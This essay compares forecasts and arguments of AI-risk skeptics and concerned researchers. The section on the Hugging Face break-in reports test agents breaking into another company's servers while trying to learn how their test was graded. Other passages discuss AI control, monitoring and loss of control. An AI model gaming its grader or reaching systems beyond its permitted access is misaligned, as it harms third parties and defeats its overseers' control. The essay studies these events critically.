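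The two groups nearly agreed about the risk over the next thousand years. The skeptics gave a 30% chance of at least one of several bad outcomes from AI, and the concerned group gave 40%. These outcomes included extinction, the loss of half the population, and a fall in human well-being below 4 on a scale of 10. The question covered a longer period and included milder outcomes, so either change could explain the agreement. But the groups still disagreed widely about a milder outcome than extinction when the period ended in 2100. Rosenberg and colleagues asked about the chance that more than 60% of humanity would die within a five-year period before then, and the median was 32% in the concerned group and 1% among the skeptics. The longer period probably explains much of the agreement, although none of the questions separated its effect from that of including low well-being.

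The remaining explanation was a difference in worldview. The skeptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the observation that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often led to the extinction of less intelligent ones, as when humans reached new continents and many large mammals died out. The concerned participants were also more willing to rely on theoretical arguments with several steps.

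A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the project objected that this is a difference in worldview only if the concerned participants trust such arguments on other subjects too. If they trust them only about AI, they may be making an exception for an idea they are attached to. Another commenter suggested that predicting a break with the past requires a longer argument than predicting that things will go on as before. The institute has not tested either suggestion and lists the question for future research.

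### A search for near-term disagreement

The 2023 participants were mostly forecasters and researchers working anonymously. Two years later, some well-known writers on AI's future tried a similar exercise in public. Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen had helped write *AI 2027* (2025), a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and then improves very quickly. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor had argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will spread gradually, as electricity and the internet did.

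In July 2025 Larsen, Kapoor and the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini attended a two-day workshop at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University. They tried to find strongly held disagreements about the next few years and were surprised when they failed. In November the participants and their co-authors published a joint essay in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, setting out what they agreed on.

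Both sides thought AI systems could match or beat human experts on most existing benchmarks (standard tests of AI ability) by 2027 or 2028. Neither would be very surprised if AI still could not reliably book a flight on an ordinary website at the end of 2029. They also agreed that "strong AGI" (artificial general intelligence) would probably not arrive before 2029. They defined this as AI that can do virtually everything people can do, just as well but faster and cheaper.

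A quick test is unlikely to tell the two views apart when their short-term predictions are similar. Suppose one side gives an 80% chance that AI will match experts on the benchmarks by 2028, and the other gives 70%. If it happens, the result favors the first side by only 1.14 to 1. The two sides would also interpret it differently. Narayanan and Kapoor think benchmarks are a poor measure of real work, so a perfect score would not persuade them that AI is about to replace software engineers. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen accept that scores differ from usefulness but think the gap is smaller, and they treat some tests of AI research skills as important evidence.

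The essay may exaggerate the agreement, because it gives few probabilities. Two people who put the chance of an event at 20% and 80% can both agree that it is "possible". Larsen and Kapoor might have found more to disagree about if each had first written down a probability for every claim. But the participants in 2023 did write down probabilities, and they too found only weak near-term cruxes.

The two camps' predictions differ over ten years. At the time of the essay, the median dates for strong AGI were 2030 for Kokotajlo, 2033 for Larsen and 2035 for Lifland. Narayanan and Kapoor did not expect it soon, and they accepted that if someone developed and deployed it within a decade, their view would have failed or would no longer be useful. Suppose one side gives this a 60% chance and the other 5%. If it happens, the outcome favors the first side by 12 to 1, and if it does not, the outcome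 favors the other by 2.4 to 1. Both sides accept this test in advance, but most AI policy decisions will come before its result.

The automation of AI research might provide an earlier test. Some companies aim to automate it completely by 2027 or 2028. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen expect AI progress to accelerate dramatically once that happens, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect obstacles such as a lack of real-world data to slow it. Narayanan and Kapoor have acknowledged that their thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI systems improve themselves in this way. The two sides are now working on measurements that could show in advance which prediction is right.

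As with the solar neutrino problem in 1975, the lack of a near-term test does not prove that the dispute is a stalemate, especially while people from both sides are trying to design such a test. One important difference is that the physicists could safely wait for an answer. Another is that the arrival of strong AGI would mainly test predictions about how fast AI develops. The skeptics in the 2023 study already expected very powerful AI this century and still considered a catastrophe unlikely.

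### Which premises divide the camps

No test would help much if the camps differed mainly in their values. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) looked for the source of the disagreement in 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman interview podcast released between 2018 and 2026.

Three language models broke each guest's statements about AI into a conclusion and its supporting premises, including premises the guest had left unstated. Each premise was a fact, a forecast, a causal claim, a definition or a value judgment. The models then compared optimistic and pessimistic arguments, even when the speakers had never met. On existential risk, 87 optimistic and 106 pessimistic conclusions made 9,182 pairs, excluding those in which both conclusions came from the same person. The models judged the conclusions contradictory in 82% of these pairs.

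The models searched each contradiction for root disagreements, meaning those that did not follow from another disagreement. The table compares how common each type was with the share expected if people disagreed about each type of premise in proportion to how often they used it.

| Type of premise | Share of root disagreements | Expected share |
|---|---|---|
| Causal claims | 40.1% | 28.6% |
| Forecasts | 25.7% | 10.7% |
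| Current facts | 19.0% | 38.6% |
| Value judgments | 11.1% | 16.6% |

The computer scientists Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy both regard human extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree about how fast AI will improve and whether people could recover from its failures. LeCun argues that AI will improve gradually and that people will develop countermeasures, as they have with earlier technologies. Yampolskiy argues that nobody can keep a self-modifying system safe forever, and that people would get no second chance after a failure.

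Koçak and colleagues found that pessimists tend to describe AI as a process whose abilities and failures its makers cannot foresee, while optimists tend to describe it as a product that its makers design and control. This is encouraging for productive disagreement, because forecasts and causal claims can be tested against evidence in a way that values cannot. It also fits what Rosenberg and colleagues found using a different method.

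A claim can be factual in principle and still be hard to test. Engineers can run experiments on whether current AI systems pursue goals that nobody gave them, but not on whether humanity would recover from losing control of a superhuman AI. They might learn little about that from the failure of a smaller system.

The study draws on podcast guests, who are not a representative sample of either camp and may leave out their real reasons. Two people checked 200 of the extracted arguments and had no reservations about 196, but language models made the comparisons that produced the table. The study covers only how the arguments differ, so it can't show which camp has better ones.

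### How the forecasts of 2022 turned out

The 2022 tournament asked its 169 experts and superforecasters about near-term events as well as extinction. By 2025 the answers to 38 of its 172 questions were known, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compared them with the forecasts. Both groups had underestimated AI, the superforecasters by more. The table shows the probability each group gave to what happened. The last column is the experts' figure divided by the superforecasters'.

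| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of mathematics problems | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| Score on MMLU, an exam in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| Score on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |

These four results are far from independent, since the same improvement in language models lies behind all of them. If they were independent, multiplying their ratios would favor the experts' picture of AI progress by about 65 to 1. The right figure is probably much nearer to the ratio for a single result, which is between 2 and 4 and still favors the experts. In 2022 the groups did make different near-term predictions about AI, and the experts' were better.

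Yet across all 38 questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate. On climate technology, the experts did worse. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024. The superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50, and the experts' was $3.50. Both groups also overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would capture from the air, the experts by nearly twice as much. Experts in both fields expected faster progress than the superforecasters did, but only the AI experts were closer to the truth. So it isn't clear whether the AI experts understood their subject better or whether specialists tend to expect fast progress in their own field.

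The institute also looked for a link between accuracy on these questions and beliefs about long-term risks, including AI, and found correlations close to zero. This was a weak test, because many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. A simple rule that assumed no change did at least as well as the individual forecasters. Still, neither camp can use the tournament to show that its members are better forecasters in general.

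More questions resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have said by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%. A "yes" would favor the experts by 9 to 1, while a "no" would favor the superforecasters by only about 1.09 to 1.

### Convergence on capabilities

In 2025 the institute set up a panel of computer scientists, economists and other experts, along with superforecasters and members of the public, to question the same people repeatedly. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes the panel's monthly surveys.

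In the summer of 2025, and again in April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and superforecasters how important AI will be by 2040. They answered on a scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver, on which credit cards are at level 7, electricity at level 8, agriculture at level 9 and the rise of humans at level 10. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that 264 of them answered both times. The experts' average rose by 0.20, from 7.86 to 8.06, and the superforecasters' by 0.39, from 7.50 to 7.89.

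The gap between them therefore fell from 0.36 to 0.17 in nine months. The same people answered both times, so newcomers cannot explain the change. Both groups moved up, and the one that started lower moved further, as one would expect if both read the same evidence the same way. Individual changes varied widely, though, with 15% of participants across the panel raising their forecast by more than a full level and 11% lowering it by that much.

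On other questions about capabilities, the difference had disappeared or reversed. The panel defined AGI as a commercial system that beats most professionals at nearly all non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. Both groups gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that such a system existed. Assuming that happens, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. The superforecasters expected that by 2028 AI would succeed at 80% of software tasks that take a human expert eight hours. The experts expected this two years later.

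Superforecasters seem to have changed their views substantially since 2022. *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* reports that those in the tournament gave a 13% chance of AGI by 2070. The panel's figures imply roughly 40% by 2047 (the 80% multiplied by the 50% that a median represents). The definitions and some of the forecasters differ, so the size of the change is uncertain, but the surprises of 2023 to 2025 justified a change in this direction.

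This convergence may also help explain why the two sides could not find near-term disagreements in 2025, since rival predictions disappear when one camp adopts the other's expectations. An observer who looked only for rival predictions in 2025 would have found few, and might have missed that the experts and superforecasters had made different predictions in 2022 and had since moved closer together.

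However, the panel's experts are not the concerned camp. In February 2026 the organizers of the Summit on Existential Security, a meeting for leading figures in AI safety and related fields, surveyed people who planned to attend. The 59 who agreed to publication gave a median date of 2033 for AI able to do more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy, including manual ones. This is 17 years earlier than the panel experts' date for AGI, even though the panel's definition left out physical work. Superforecasters have moved closer to experts in general, but both groups are still far from the people who worry most.

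### Forecasts of catastrophe

In May and June 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel about catastrophe, which it defined as the death of more than a tenth of the world's population within five years. The 2022 tournament used the same threshold. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the experts' median forecasts for slow and for rapid AI progress up to 2030. Its *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) adds the experts' medians with no assumption about the pace of progress, and forecasts by four leading AI models.

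| Who forecast a catastrophe caused by AI | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| AI experts, 2022 | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Panel experts, 2026, if progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Panel experts, 2026, no assumption | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Panel experts, 2026, if progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| AI models, September 2026 | 0.47% | 6% | 12.3% |

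The table does not show that experts have lowered their estimates or moved closer to the superforecasters. The experts' figure in the last column is 12% for 2022 and 5% for 2026, but the experts were different people. The tournament's experts included researchers who specialized in existential risk, while the panel covers a wider range of professions. Checking whether the gap has narrowed would also require a 2026 median for superforecasters.

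Even if everyone agreed about how fast AI will improve, much of the disagreement about catastrophe would probably remain. In the conditional forecasts, the median expert puts the probability of catastrophe at 10% if progress is rapid, five times as high as if it is slow. The pace of AI therefore matters to these experts, but even certainty about rapid progress would leave their median at 10%. Half of the safety leaders in the February survey put the risk at 25% or more, although they were answering a different question.

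The panel also forecast whether AI would cause a smaller disaster by 2050, defined as an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. The median expert gave this a 62% chance and the median superforecaster 70%, so superforecasters are not generally complacent about AI. In their written explanations, forecasters disagreed about whether such harm would grow into a catastrophe, and some expected early disasters to prompt protective measures in time. LeCun and Yampolskiy have much the same disagreement about whether people could recover from AI's failures.

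The AI models' forecasts are hard to interpret. They were close to the 2022 experts' figures, and for 2050 they ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%. In July 2026 one model matched superforecasters on the institute's forecasting test, which gives some reason to take the models seriously, but that test cannot measure how well they forecast events many decades away. The models also learned from text written by both camps, so their forecasts are not independent evidence.

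### Why the numbers are hard to compare

The safety leaders gave a median probability of 25% to "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100". This is broader than the panel's definition because it includes people losing power without dying, but narrower because it might exclude a disaster that killed 15% of humanity. One respondent put extinction itself below 10% and thought permanent disempowerment much more likely. Answers ranged from 5% to 95%, with the middle half between 14% and 50%. Most people who attend a meeting about existential risk have already concluded that the risk deserves their time, so the survey reflects the views of concerned people rather than those of experts in general.

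The concerned group in the 2023 collaboration also started at a median of 25%. Both the people and the question have changed since then, so the matching figures don't show that the camp's view has stayed the same for three years. If some of the safety leaders' 25% is for a future in which people survive but no longer hold power, their probability of extinction or collapse may be lower than the 2023 group's was.

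The threshold for catastrophe can make an even bigger difference. MIT and the University of Queensland surveyed 272 experts, who gave about a one in five chance that dangerous AI capabilities would cause catastrophic harm within five years. The panel's experts gave a catastrophe by 2030 only a 0.3% chance, about a seventieth of that. But the survey's definition of catastrophic harm, quoted in International Business Times' *Scientists Were Asked About Top AI-Related Risks* (2026), included financial losses of more than $100 billion, so a very expensive cyberattack could qualify without killing anyone. The article's headline says that one in five scientists think AI could develop dangerous capabilities, which confuses the average probability experts gave with the share of experts who hold a view.

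The Forecasting Research Institute has had a similar problem with its own panel. It originally presented 23% and 28% as the experts' probabilities of rapid and slow AI progress by 2030. Readers pointed out that the question had asked what share of the panel would later choose each scenario as the best description of events. A forecaster certain of moderate progress might still expect a quarter of the panel to call it rapid. The institute revised its wording after the discussion under *Introducing LEAP*. Its 2026 question about AGI also depends on what the panel will later agree on, so it measures expectations about opinions as well as about technology.

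These problems affect the question of catastrophe more than the question of capabilities. The evidence that experts and superforecasters are converging on AI's importance comes from asking the same people the same question twice. The nearest equivalent for catastrophe is still the 2023 collaboration, which lasted two months and left the skeptics' views almost unchanged. The institute could learn a good deal by asking the same 22 people its 2023 questions again. If the skeptics now expect powerful AI much sooner but still put the probability of catastrophe at 0.12%, then their disagreement with the concerned group did not come from different expectations about capabilities.

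## AI catastrophe: how the two camps argue and change their minds

The participants in the 2023 adversarial collaboration could summarize each other's arguments well, but they had spent weeks learning to do so, which most people with a view on AI catastrophe have never tried. Evidence about how the camps treat each other outside such projects comes from a survey, a few long critiques and the reactions to several surprises in 2026.

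### What AI experts know about the case for worry

Concerned researchers often suspect that skeptics have never encountered the best arguments for concern. To test this, Field (2025) surveyed 111 people with research or work experience in AI for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*. They were about 10% of the 1,090 people Field emailed, most of whom had published papers at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference. Respondents rated how well they knew four ideas from AI safety and four from ordinary machine learning. The table shows seven of the eight, leaving out machine learning algorithms, which every respondent knew at least a little about.

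| Idea | Share who had at most heard of it |
|---|---|
| The alignment problem | 33% |
| Scalable oversight (supervising AI that is more capable than its supervisors) | 58% |
| Instrumental convergence | 63% |
| Coherent extrapolated volition (having AI pursue what wiser, better-informed people would want) | 77% |
| Logistic regression | 2% |
| Markov random fields | 41% |
| Empirical risk minimization | 43% |

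Instrumental convergence is the tendency of intelligent systems with very different goals to pursue the same subgoals, such as staying switched on. Many arguments for AI catastrophe depend on it, yet only 21% of the experts knew it well or fairly well. (The paper's abstract wrongly gives this as the share who had heard of it.)

People who knew the safety ideas tended to worry more. Of those familiar with scalable oversight, 15% agreed that we can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of the rest. People who knew about instrumental convergence were less likely to think that catastrophic risks are overstated, but the correlation was weak (−0.23), accounting for only about 5% of the variation in answers. Field concludes that skepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with its premises.

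Skepticism could also cause unfamiliarity, because researchers have little time and skip literature they expect to be poor. Some respondents rejected the arguments on their merits. One wrote that the passage Field had asked respondents to read contained "no evidence, just the usual dramatic narrativization of events", and another objected to extrapolating from a graph.

Other results in the survey also make ignorance a less likely explanation. More than 40% of the experts barely knew two standard ideas from machine learning, so not knowing a specialist term is common even within their own field. And 51% agreed that advanced AI will develop drives for self-preservation and control, which is much of what instrumental convergence predicts. Some of them probably knew the idea but not its name.

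Field also ran a small experiment that randomly assigned each participant one of four passages to read. Three were warnings about powerful technology, including one by Stuart Russell, co-author of a leading AI textbook, and the fourth was a news article that did not mention catastrophe. Opinions hardly changed after any of the passages. If skeptics disagreed only because they hadn't seen the arguments, Russell's explanation should have changed their opinions more, although five minutes of reading is not enough to learn the literature.

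The sample is also a problem. Safety researchers made up 9.3% of respondents, and most came from the Cambridge fellowship that funded the survey. Their average ratings in Field's results are all multiples of one seventh, which suggests that only seven of them rated the statements. Because they both know the vocabulary and worry about AI, even seven people could noticeably strengthen such a weak correlation. The correlation would be better evidence if it also held among the academics alone.

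The 2023 collaboration tested the explanation more directly. Its skeptics hardly changed their forecasts, so at least some people remain skeptical even when they know the arguments well.

### Two teams criticize each other

The camps' fullest exchange is between the *AI 2027* team and Narayanan and Kapoor, who wrote *AI as Normal Technology*. In 2025 the *AI 2027* team replied in AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, which quotes their opponents at length and disputes six of their theses. Narayanan and Kapoor attribute the reply to Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*.

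Alexander's answer on control is a good example of engagement. Narayanan and Kapoor had argued that companies can manage AI by auditing it, monitoring it and limiting its access, even if they have not solved alignment. Alexander accepted that this works while AI is close to human ability, and thought it might gain valuable time. But he compared relying on it later to relying on an encrypted web connection against Mossad, the Israeli intelligence service. Encryption stops ordinary criminals, but not an opponent with a state's resources. So besides using computer security, spy agencies try to make sure their own agents are not working for the enemy.

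Alexander also attacked a distinction that Narayanan and Kapoor use to set priorities. They call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk because research might yet show that its true probability is zero. They compare it to an asteroid that astronomers in early 2025 gave a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, until further measurements resolved the question. They do not consider nuclear war speculative in this sense, because the uncertainty comes mostly from events that have not happened yet. Alexander replied that two groups of skilled forecasters had disagreed by a factor of ten about the yearly risk of dying in a nuclear war, so that risk has no solid number either. He added that harms they do take seriously, such as the erosion of social trust, are just as speculative.

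The exchange went worse on the limits of AI. Narayanan and Kapoor had predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Alexander replied that humans evolved on the African savanna, under no pressure to forecast as well as possible. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) objected that they had expressly rejected a biological view of human ability. In their view, human ability depends on tools, including AI, so better AI also makes the humans it is compared with more capable. Alexander had also discussed tools, but as evidence that there is no fixed human level of ability. Both sides believe that human forecasting keeps improving, and each treats this as support for its own position.

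The forecasting prediction can at least be tested. An AI model matched superforecasters in July 2026, but this did not refute the prediction, because it was about outperforming people, particularly teams using simple software.

Narayanan and Kapoor decided not to answer Alexander point by point because they felt that his reply "mostly talks past us" and expected to talk past him in turn. They think the two essays express whole worldviews, each with its own assumptions, vocabulary and standards of evidence. Someone who combines parts of both in search of a middle ground may contradict themselves. For instance, the *AI 2027* team kept asking what the world would look like in 2035 or 2045 and regarded the lack of a scenario as a defect, while Narayanan and Kapoor think such scenarios make sense only within that team's worldview. Alexander was surprised that they barely mention self-improving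 AI, which is the crux for him. They had said little about it because they expect the main obstacles to lie outside the technology.

This explanation has some support. Field found that experts' beliefs fall into two clusters, AI as a controllable tool and AI as an uncontrollable agent. But the explanation also gives either team an easy way to treat a criticism as a misunderstanding. The teams also disagree about present facts that anyone could check. Alexander cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an American Medical Association survey in which most doctors used AI, but often for tasks such as transcribing notes. Only about 12% had asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before.

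Narayanan and Kapoor observe that as more data arrive, each side becomes more certain of its own view of how fast AI is being adopted. People polarize in this way when they share evidence but disagree about a second factor, in this case what counts as adoption. An agreed measure, such as the share of diagnoses in which a doctor consulted AI, would remove much of the disagreement.

In other ways the two teams engage more closely than most opponents in science. By September 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor had taken part in eight to ten moderated conversations with people who disagreed with them, which they find more productive than written rebuttals. Alexander's team called them "75% allies and only 25% opponents", and the two teams published their joint essay in Asterisk in November 2025. The disagreement has also changed some of Narayanan and Kapoor's research. They plan to turn their project for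 testing AI agents into an early warning system for important new abilities.

### Arguments about motives

Much of the public argument in 2026 was about motives instead. Some critics dismissed warnings of catastrophe as "doom marketing", a way for AI companies to make their products look powerful. Some people who gave these warnings complained of industry-backed attacks. Field had noted in 2025 that the online debate was turning tribal, with each side calling the other "doomers" or "accelerationists".

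Neither accusation is strong evidence about the probability of a catastrophe. A motive makes a statement less informative, because the speaker might have made it even if it were false. Suppose a company would have a 90% chance of warning the public if the danger were real and a 60% chance if it were not. Its warning then raises the odds that the danger is real, but only by a factor of 1.5. Reassurance from a company that hopes to avoid regulation is weaker evidence of safety for the same reason.

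A speaker's record is a better guide to their reliability than their motive. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress most, and AI experts less. Only the leaders of AI companies were generally too optimistic, and only slightly. Todd estimates that things they expected within six months took six to 18 months. Todd also admits to having underestimated 2025 progress in an earlier article that many readers accused of repeating company hype. An observer who ignored the companies' leaders because of their financial interests would therefore have missed useful forecasts about capabilities, although this record does not show that the leaders are right about catastrophe.

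### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 hundreds of AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with little supervision) broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI had been testing the agents, and according to Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, the agents were trying to find out how the test was graded. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* reports that afterward a congressional subcommittee asked for a briefing, state attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve its records, and OpenAI engaged two outside organizations, METR and Redwood Research, to assess the agents' behavior.

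Kapoor and Narayanan describe how AI safety researchers and cybersecurity practitioners saw the event differently. The safety researchers largely saw a failure of alignment. They expect the problem to get worse as agents learn to reason covertly, and later incidents to be more common and more damaging. The cybersecurity practitioners largely saw a company that had neglected basic precautions, and did not think the agents had reached a new level of skill.

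Several commentators on security and technology made versions of the second argument. Martin's first lesson from a run of such incidents, which also involved Britain's AI Security Institute, is that testers must monitor and control their test environments. The Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* recalls the Morris Worm of 1988, a program that spread out of control through the early internet after a student released it. The comparison suggests that people can recover from such a shock. But the article also passes on a warning that malicious people will soon deliberately deploy swarms of better-prepared agents.

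Other skeptics objected mainly to the way people talked about the incident. One podcast described the agents as "three consecutive secret AI civilizations". Newport, in *Are We at War with AI Agent “Civilizations”?*, attributes such language to commentators long primed by stories of AI escaping human control. Sinha (2026), in *Artificial or ‘Super Intelligent’?*, argues that the panic over rogue minds and the hype about AI are equally misleading because both rely on metaphors that distort public understanding and the law. Archer and Suhendra (2026), in *The AIs Are Not Going Rogue*, deny that the systems are going rogue but accept that they pose risks. Such criticism can be useful, since a word like "civilization" implies intentions and loyalties that nobody has demonstrated. But it does not answer the safety researchers' argument, which does not depend on this language.

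The alignment and security explanations are compatible, since the first explains why the agents tried to break in and the second explains why they were able to. But they lead to different predictions. If Kapoor and Narayanan are right that known methods of control would have prevented the incident, companies that adopt those methods should have few incidents like it for now. If the safety researchers are right, incidents should become more serious as agents become more capable, even at careful companies. A public record of incidents that also listed each company's precautions could distinguish the two views within a few years.

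### Whether anyone had said what it would mean

In February 2026, the Institute for Security and Technology published *AI Loss of Control Risk*, which sets out five warning levels. At level 0, nobody observes any sign of losing control. At level 1, signs appear only in research or controlled tests, and level 2 includes isolated incidents in real use. After the break-in, the institute applied the framework to it and noted that the agents had no legitimate reason to reach the open internet from an isolated research environment.

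The scale fixed in advance what observers should look for, but it has two limitations as a test. First, when agents in a controlled test break into another company's live servers, the event seems to belong partly to level 1 and partly to level 2. Second, the scale doesn't include how probable events at each level would be if a catastrophe were likely or if it were unlikely, so observers can't use it to work out how far to change their credence.

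The skeptics in the 2023 collaboration came closer to doing that when they said they would worry more if METR found that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The break-in was related to that question but did not settle it, because an investigation of one incident is not a test of those abilities.

The two teams behind the joint essay also agreed in November 2025 that alignment was unsolved, and that AI systems would continue to be misaligned, often in ways that evaluations do not detect. They agreed that developers should therefore treat every system as possibly misaligned. So the agents' misbehavior should not have surprised either team much. It tested whether companies would take the precautions that both teams had recommended.

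How much the break-in should change someone's mind depends on how strongly they expected it. Suppose someone puts the risk of catastrophe at 20% and thought such an incident 90% likely. After the incident, their estimate can reasonably rise to at most about 22% (20% divided by 90%), and only if it would have fallen to zero without one. So someone who says they expected the incident cannot also treat it as a strong reason for new alarm. A skeptic who puts the risk at 1% and thought the incident only 10% likely could reasonably raise their estimate to as much as 10%, though a much smaller change might also be correct.

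### What Kapoor and Narayanan revised

In September 2026 Kapoor and Narayanan published a 13,000-word essay on these incidents that includes a list of their own mistakes. They wrote that they had paid too little attention to dangers that arise while companies develop and test AI, before releasing it, and had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions. They also wrote that they had underplayed how uneven AI's abilities are, which led them to underestimate how fast it could improve in fields such as cybersecurity.

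These were substantial concessions. A year earlier they had summarized their core thesis as the claim that AI's benefits and risks arise when people deploy it, not when companies develop it. The Hugging Face incident was a small counterexample, because the harm came from a test. They had also written that controlling AI without alignment "doesn't even seem particularly hard" and requires no scientific breakthroughs. They now write that control "is not a solved problem" and call for research into better methods, for usable tools based on existing ones, and for changes in how companies are run so that staff use them.

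Alexander's critique had made one of these points in 2025. Narayanan and Kapoor had argued that nobody would give an AI system important responsibilities before it had proved reliable in lesser ones. Alexander countered with the example of a chatbot that praised Hitler after a large social network released it without adequate checks. He accused them of hoping for a world in which cautious adults run the AI companies. The critique alone does not seem to have changed their minds, but they conceded much of the same point after the incidents occurred. Observers who look for a critique's effects only in the direct reply can easily miss a later concession like this.

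Kapoor and Narayanan also list what they think has held up, above all their "continuity hypothesis". The agents' behavior became public while the agents were still far from causing serious harm and were bad at hiding their traces. Even this small harm provoked a fierce reaction, and Kapoor and Narayanan give the safety community some credit for that. They see this as evidence that society can notice such problems and respond in time.

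That evidence supports their view only to the extent that the other view predicted something different. We would also expect clumsy early attempts if alignment failures become dangerous later, once agents are better at concealment. Suppose the chance of a visible and fairly harmless first incident was 90% if society will keep up with AI, and 70% if it will not. The incident then favors the optimistic view by only about 1.3 to 1. Their argument resembles the defenses that Tetlock's experts gave for failed forecasts, although Kapoor and Narayanan also list their own errors.

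They publish no probabilities of AI catastrophe because they think such numbers have no sound basis, so an observer cannot compare earlier and later estimates to calculate whether they changed their minds enough. Their general position has not changed. They still regard the incidents as mainly a security problem, favor spending on control over spending on alignment, and reject the idea that an agent outside human control is catastrophic in itself. Whether their revisions are more than repairs to that position depends on what happens at companies that follow their advice.

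### How the authors of *AI 2027* moved their dates

The concerned team publishes many numbers, which makes its changes of mind easier to check. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) described a scenario in which AI becomes superhuman in 2027. In November 2025 they added a note explaining that 2027 had been their single most likely year for this, and that their median dates were somewhat later.

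The table gives median dates for two of the authors. The dates are not all comparable, because the team changed the milestone it was forecasting. An automated coder is an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. A superhuman AI researcher is an AI so useful that the company would rather lose its human research staff than stop using AI for research, even if those staff were the best human researchers in the world.

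| Date of forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Strong AGI | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | Strong AGI | 2030 | 2035 |
| Around January 2026 | Automated coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

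During 2025 they moved their dates later. The new model in AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full automation of coding about three to five years later than their earlier one had, in large part because they now expected AI to speed up AI research less before that point. Kokotajlo admitted that "things seem to be going somewhat slower than the AI 2027 scenario" (Irish Examiner, *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*).

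Other safety researchers also reported that progress had been slower than they had thought it might be. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) reported having seen reasonable arguments that by August 2025 AI might complete, half the time, programming tasks that take a person eight hours, but it did not reach that level. The length of task that AI could manage had been doubling about every 135 days that year, only a little faster than in 2024, when it doubled about every 185 days.

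In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo calculated that progress on their numerical predictions had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace (*Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, 2026). They raised the figure to about 75% in July after more data came in. By then they were moving their forecast dates earlier again. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) attributes the change in April to new models that completed longer tasks than expected, a revised set of measurements and one new model's impressive performance. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added two methods, based on how much AI speeds up programmers and on AI companies' revenue. The results were similar, and the dates moved only slightly.

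Changes in both directions are a good sign, because nobody should be able to predict a rational forecaster's next change. The team also recorded its reasons and kept its old forecasts public, which few of Tetlock's experts did.

The largest change came in November. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) convert this to a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. In August, even the most aggressive version of their model, Kokotajlo's, had implied less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. They acknowledged that their model had been wrong and looked for the cause, but reached no firm conclusion. All of them now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down.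 In August, Lifland had put the chance of even an automated coder arriving by June 2027 at 10%.

This is a large response to a surprise, as the fourth marker requires, but it may be too large. METR's figure was an estimate, and METR would not have been surprised by a true value anywhere from 1.3 to 3. If a forecaster gives a 4% chance to a speed-up of at least 1.7, and thinks an evaluator would report a real speed-up of that size 80% of the time, then the probability the forecaster assigns after such a report depends heavily on how often the evaluator would make one by mistake.

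| Chance of a mistaken report | Credence in the speed-up after the report |
|---|---|
| 2% | 63% |
| 10% | 25% |
| 30% | 10% |

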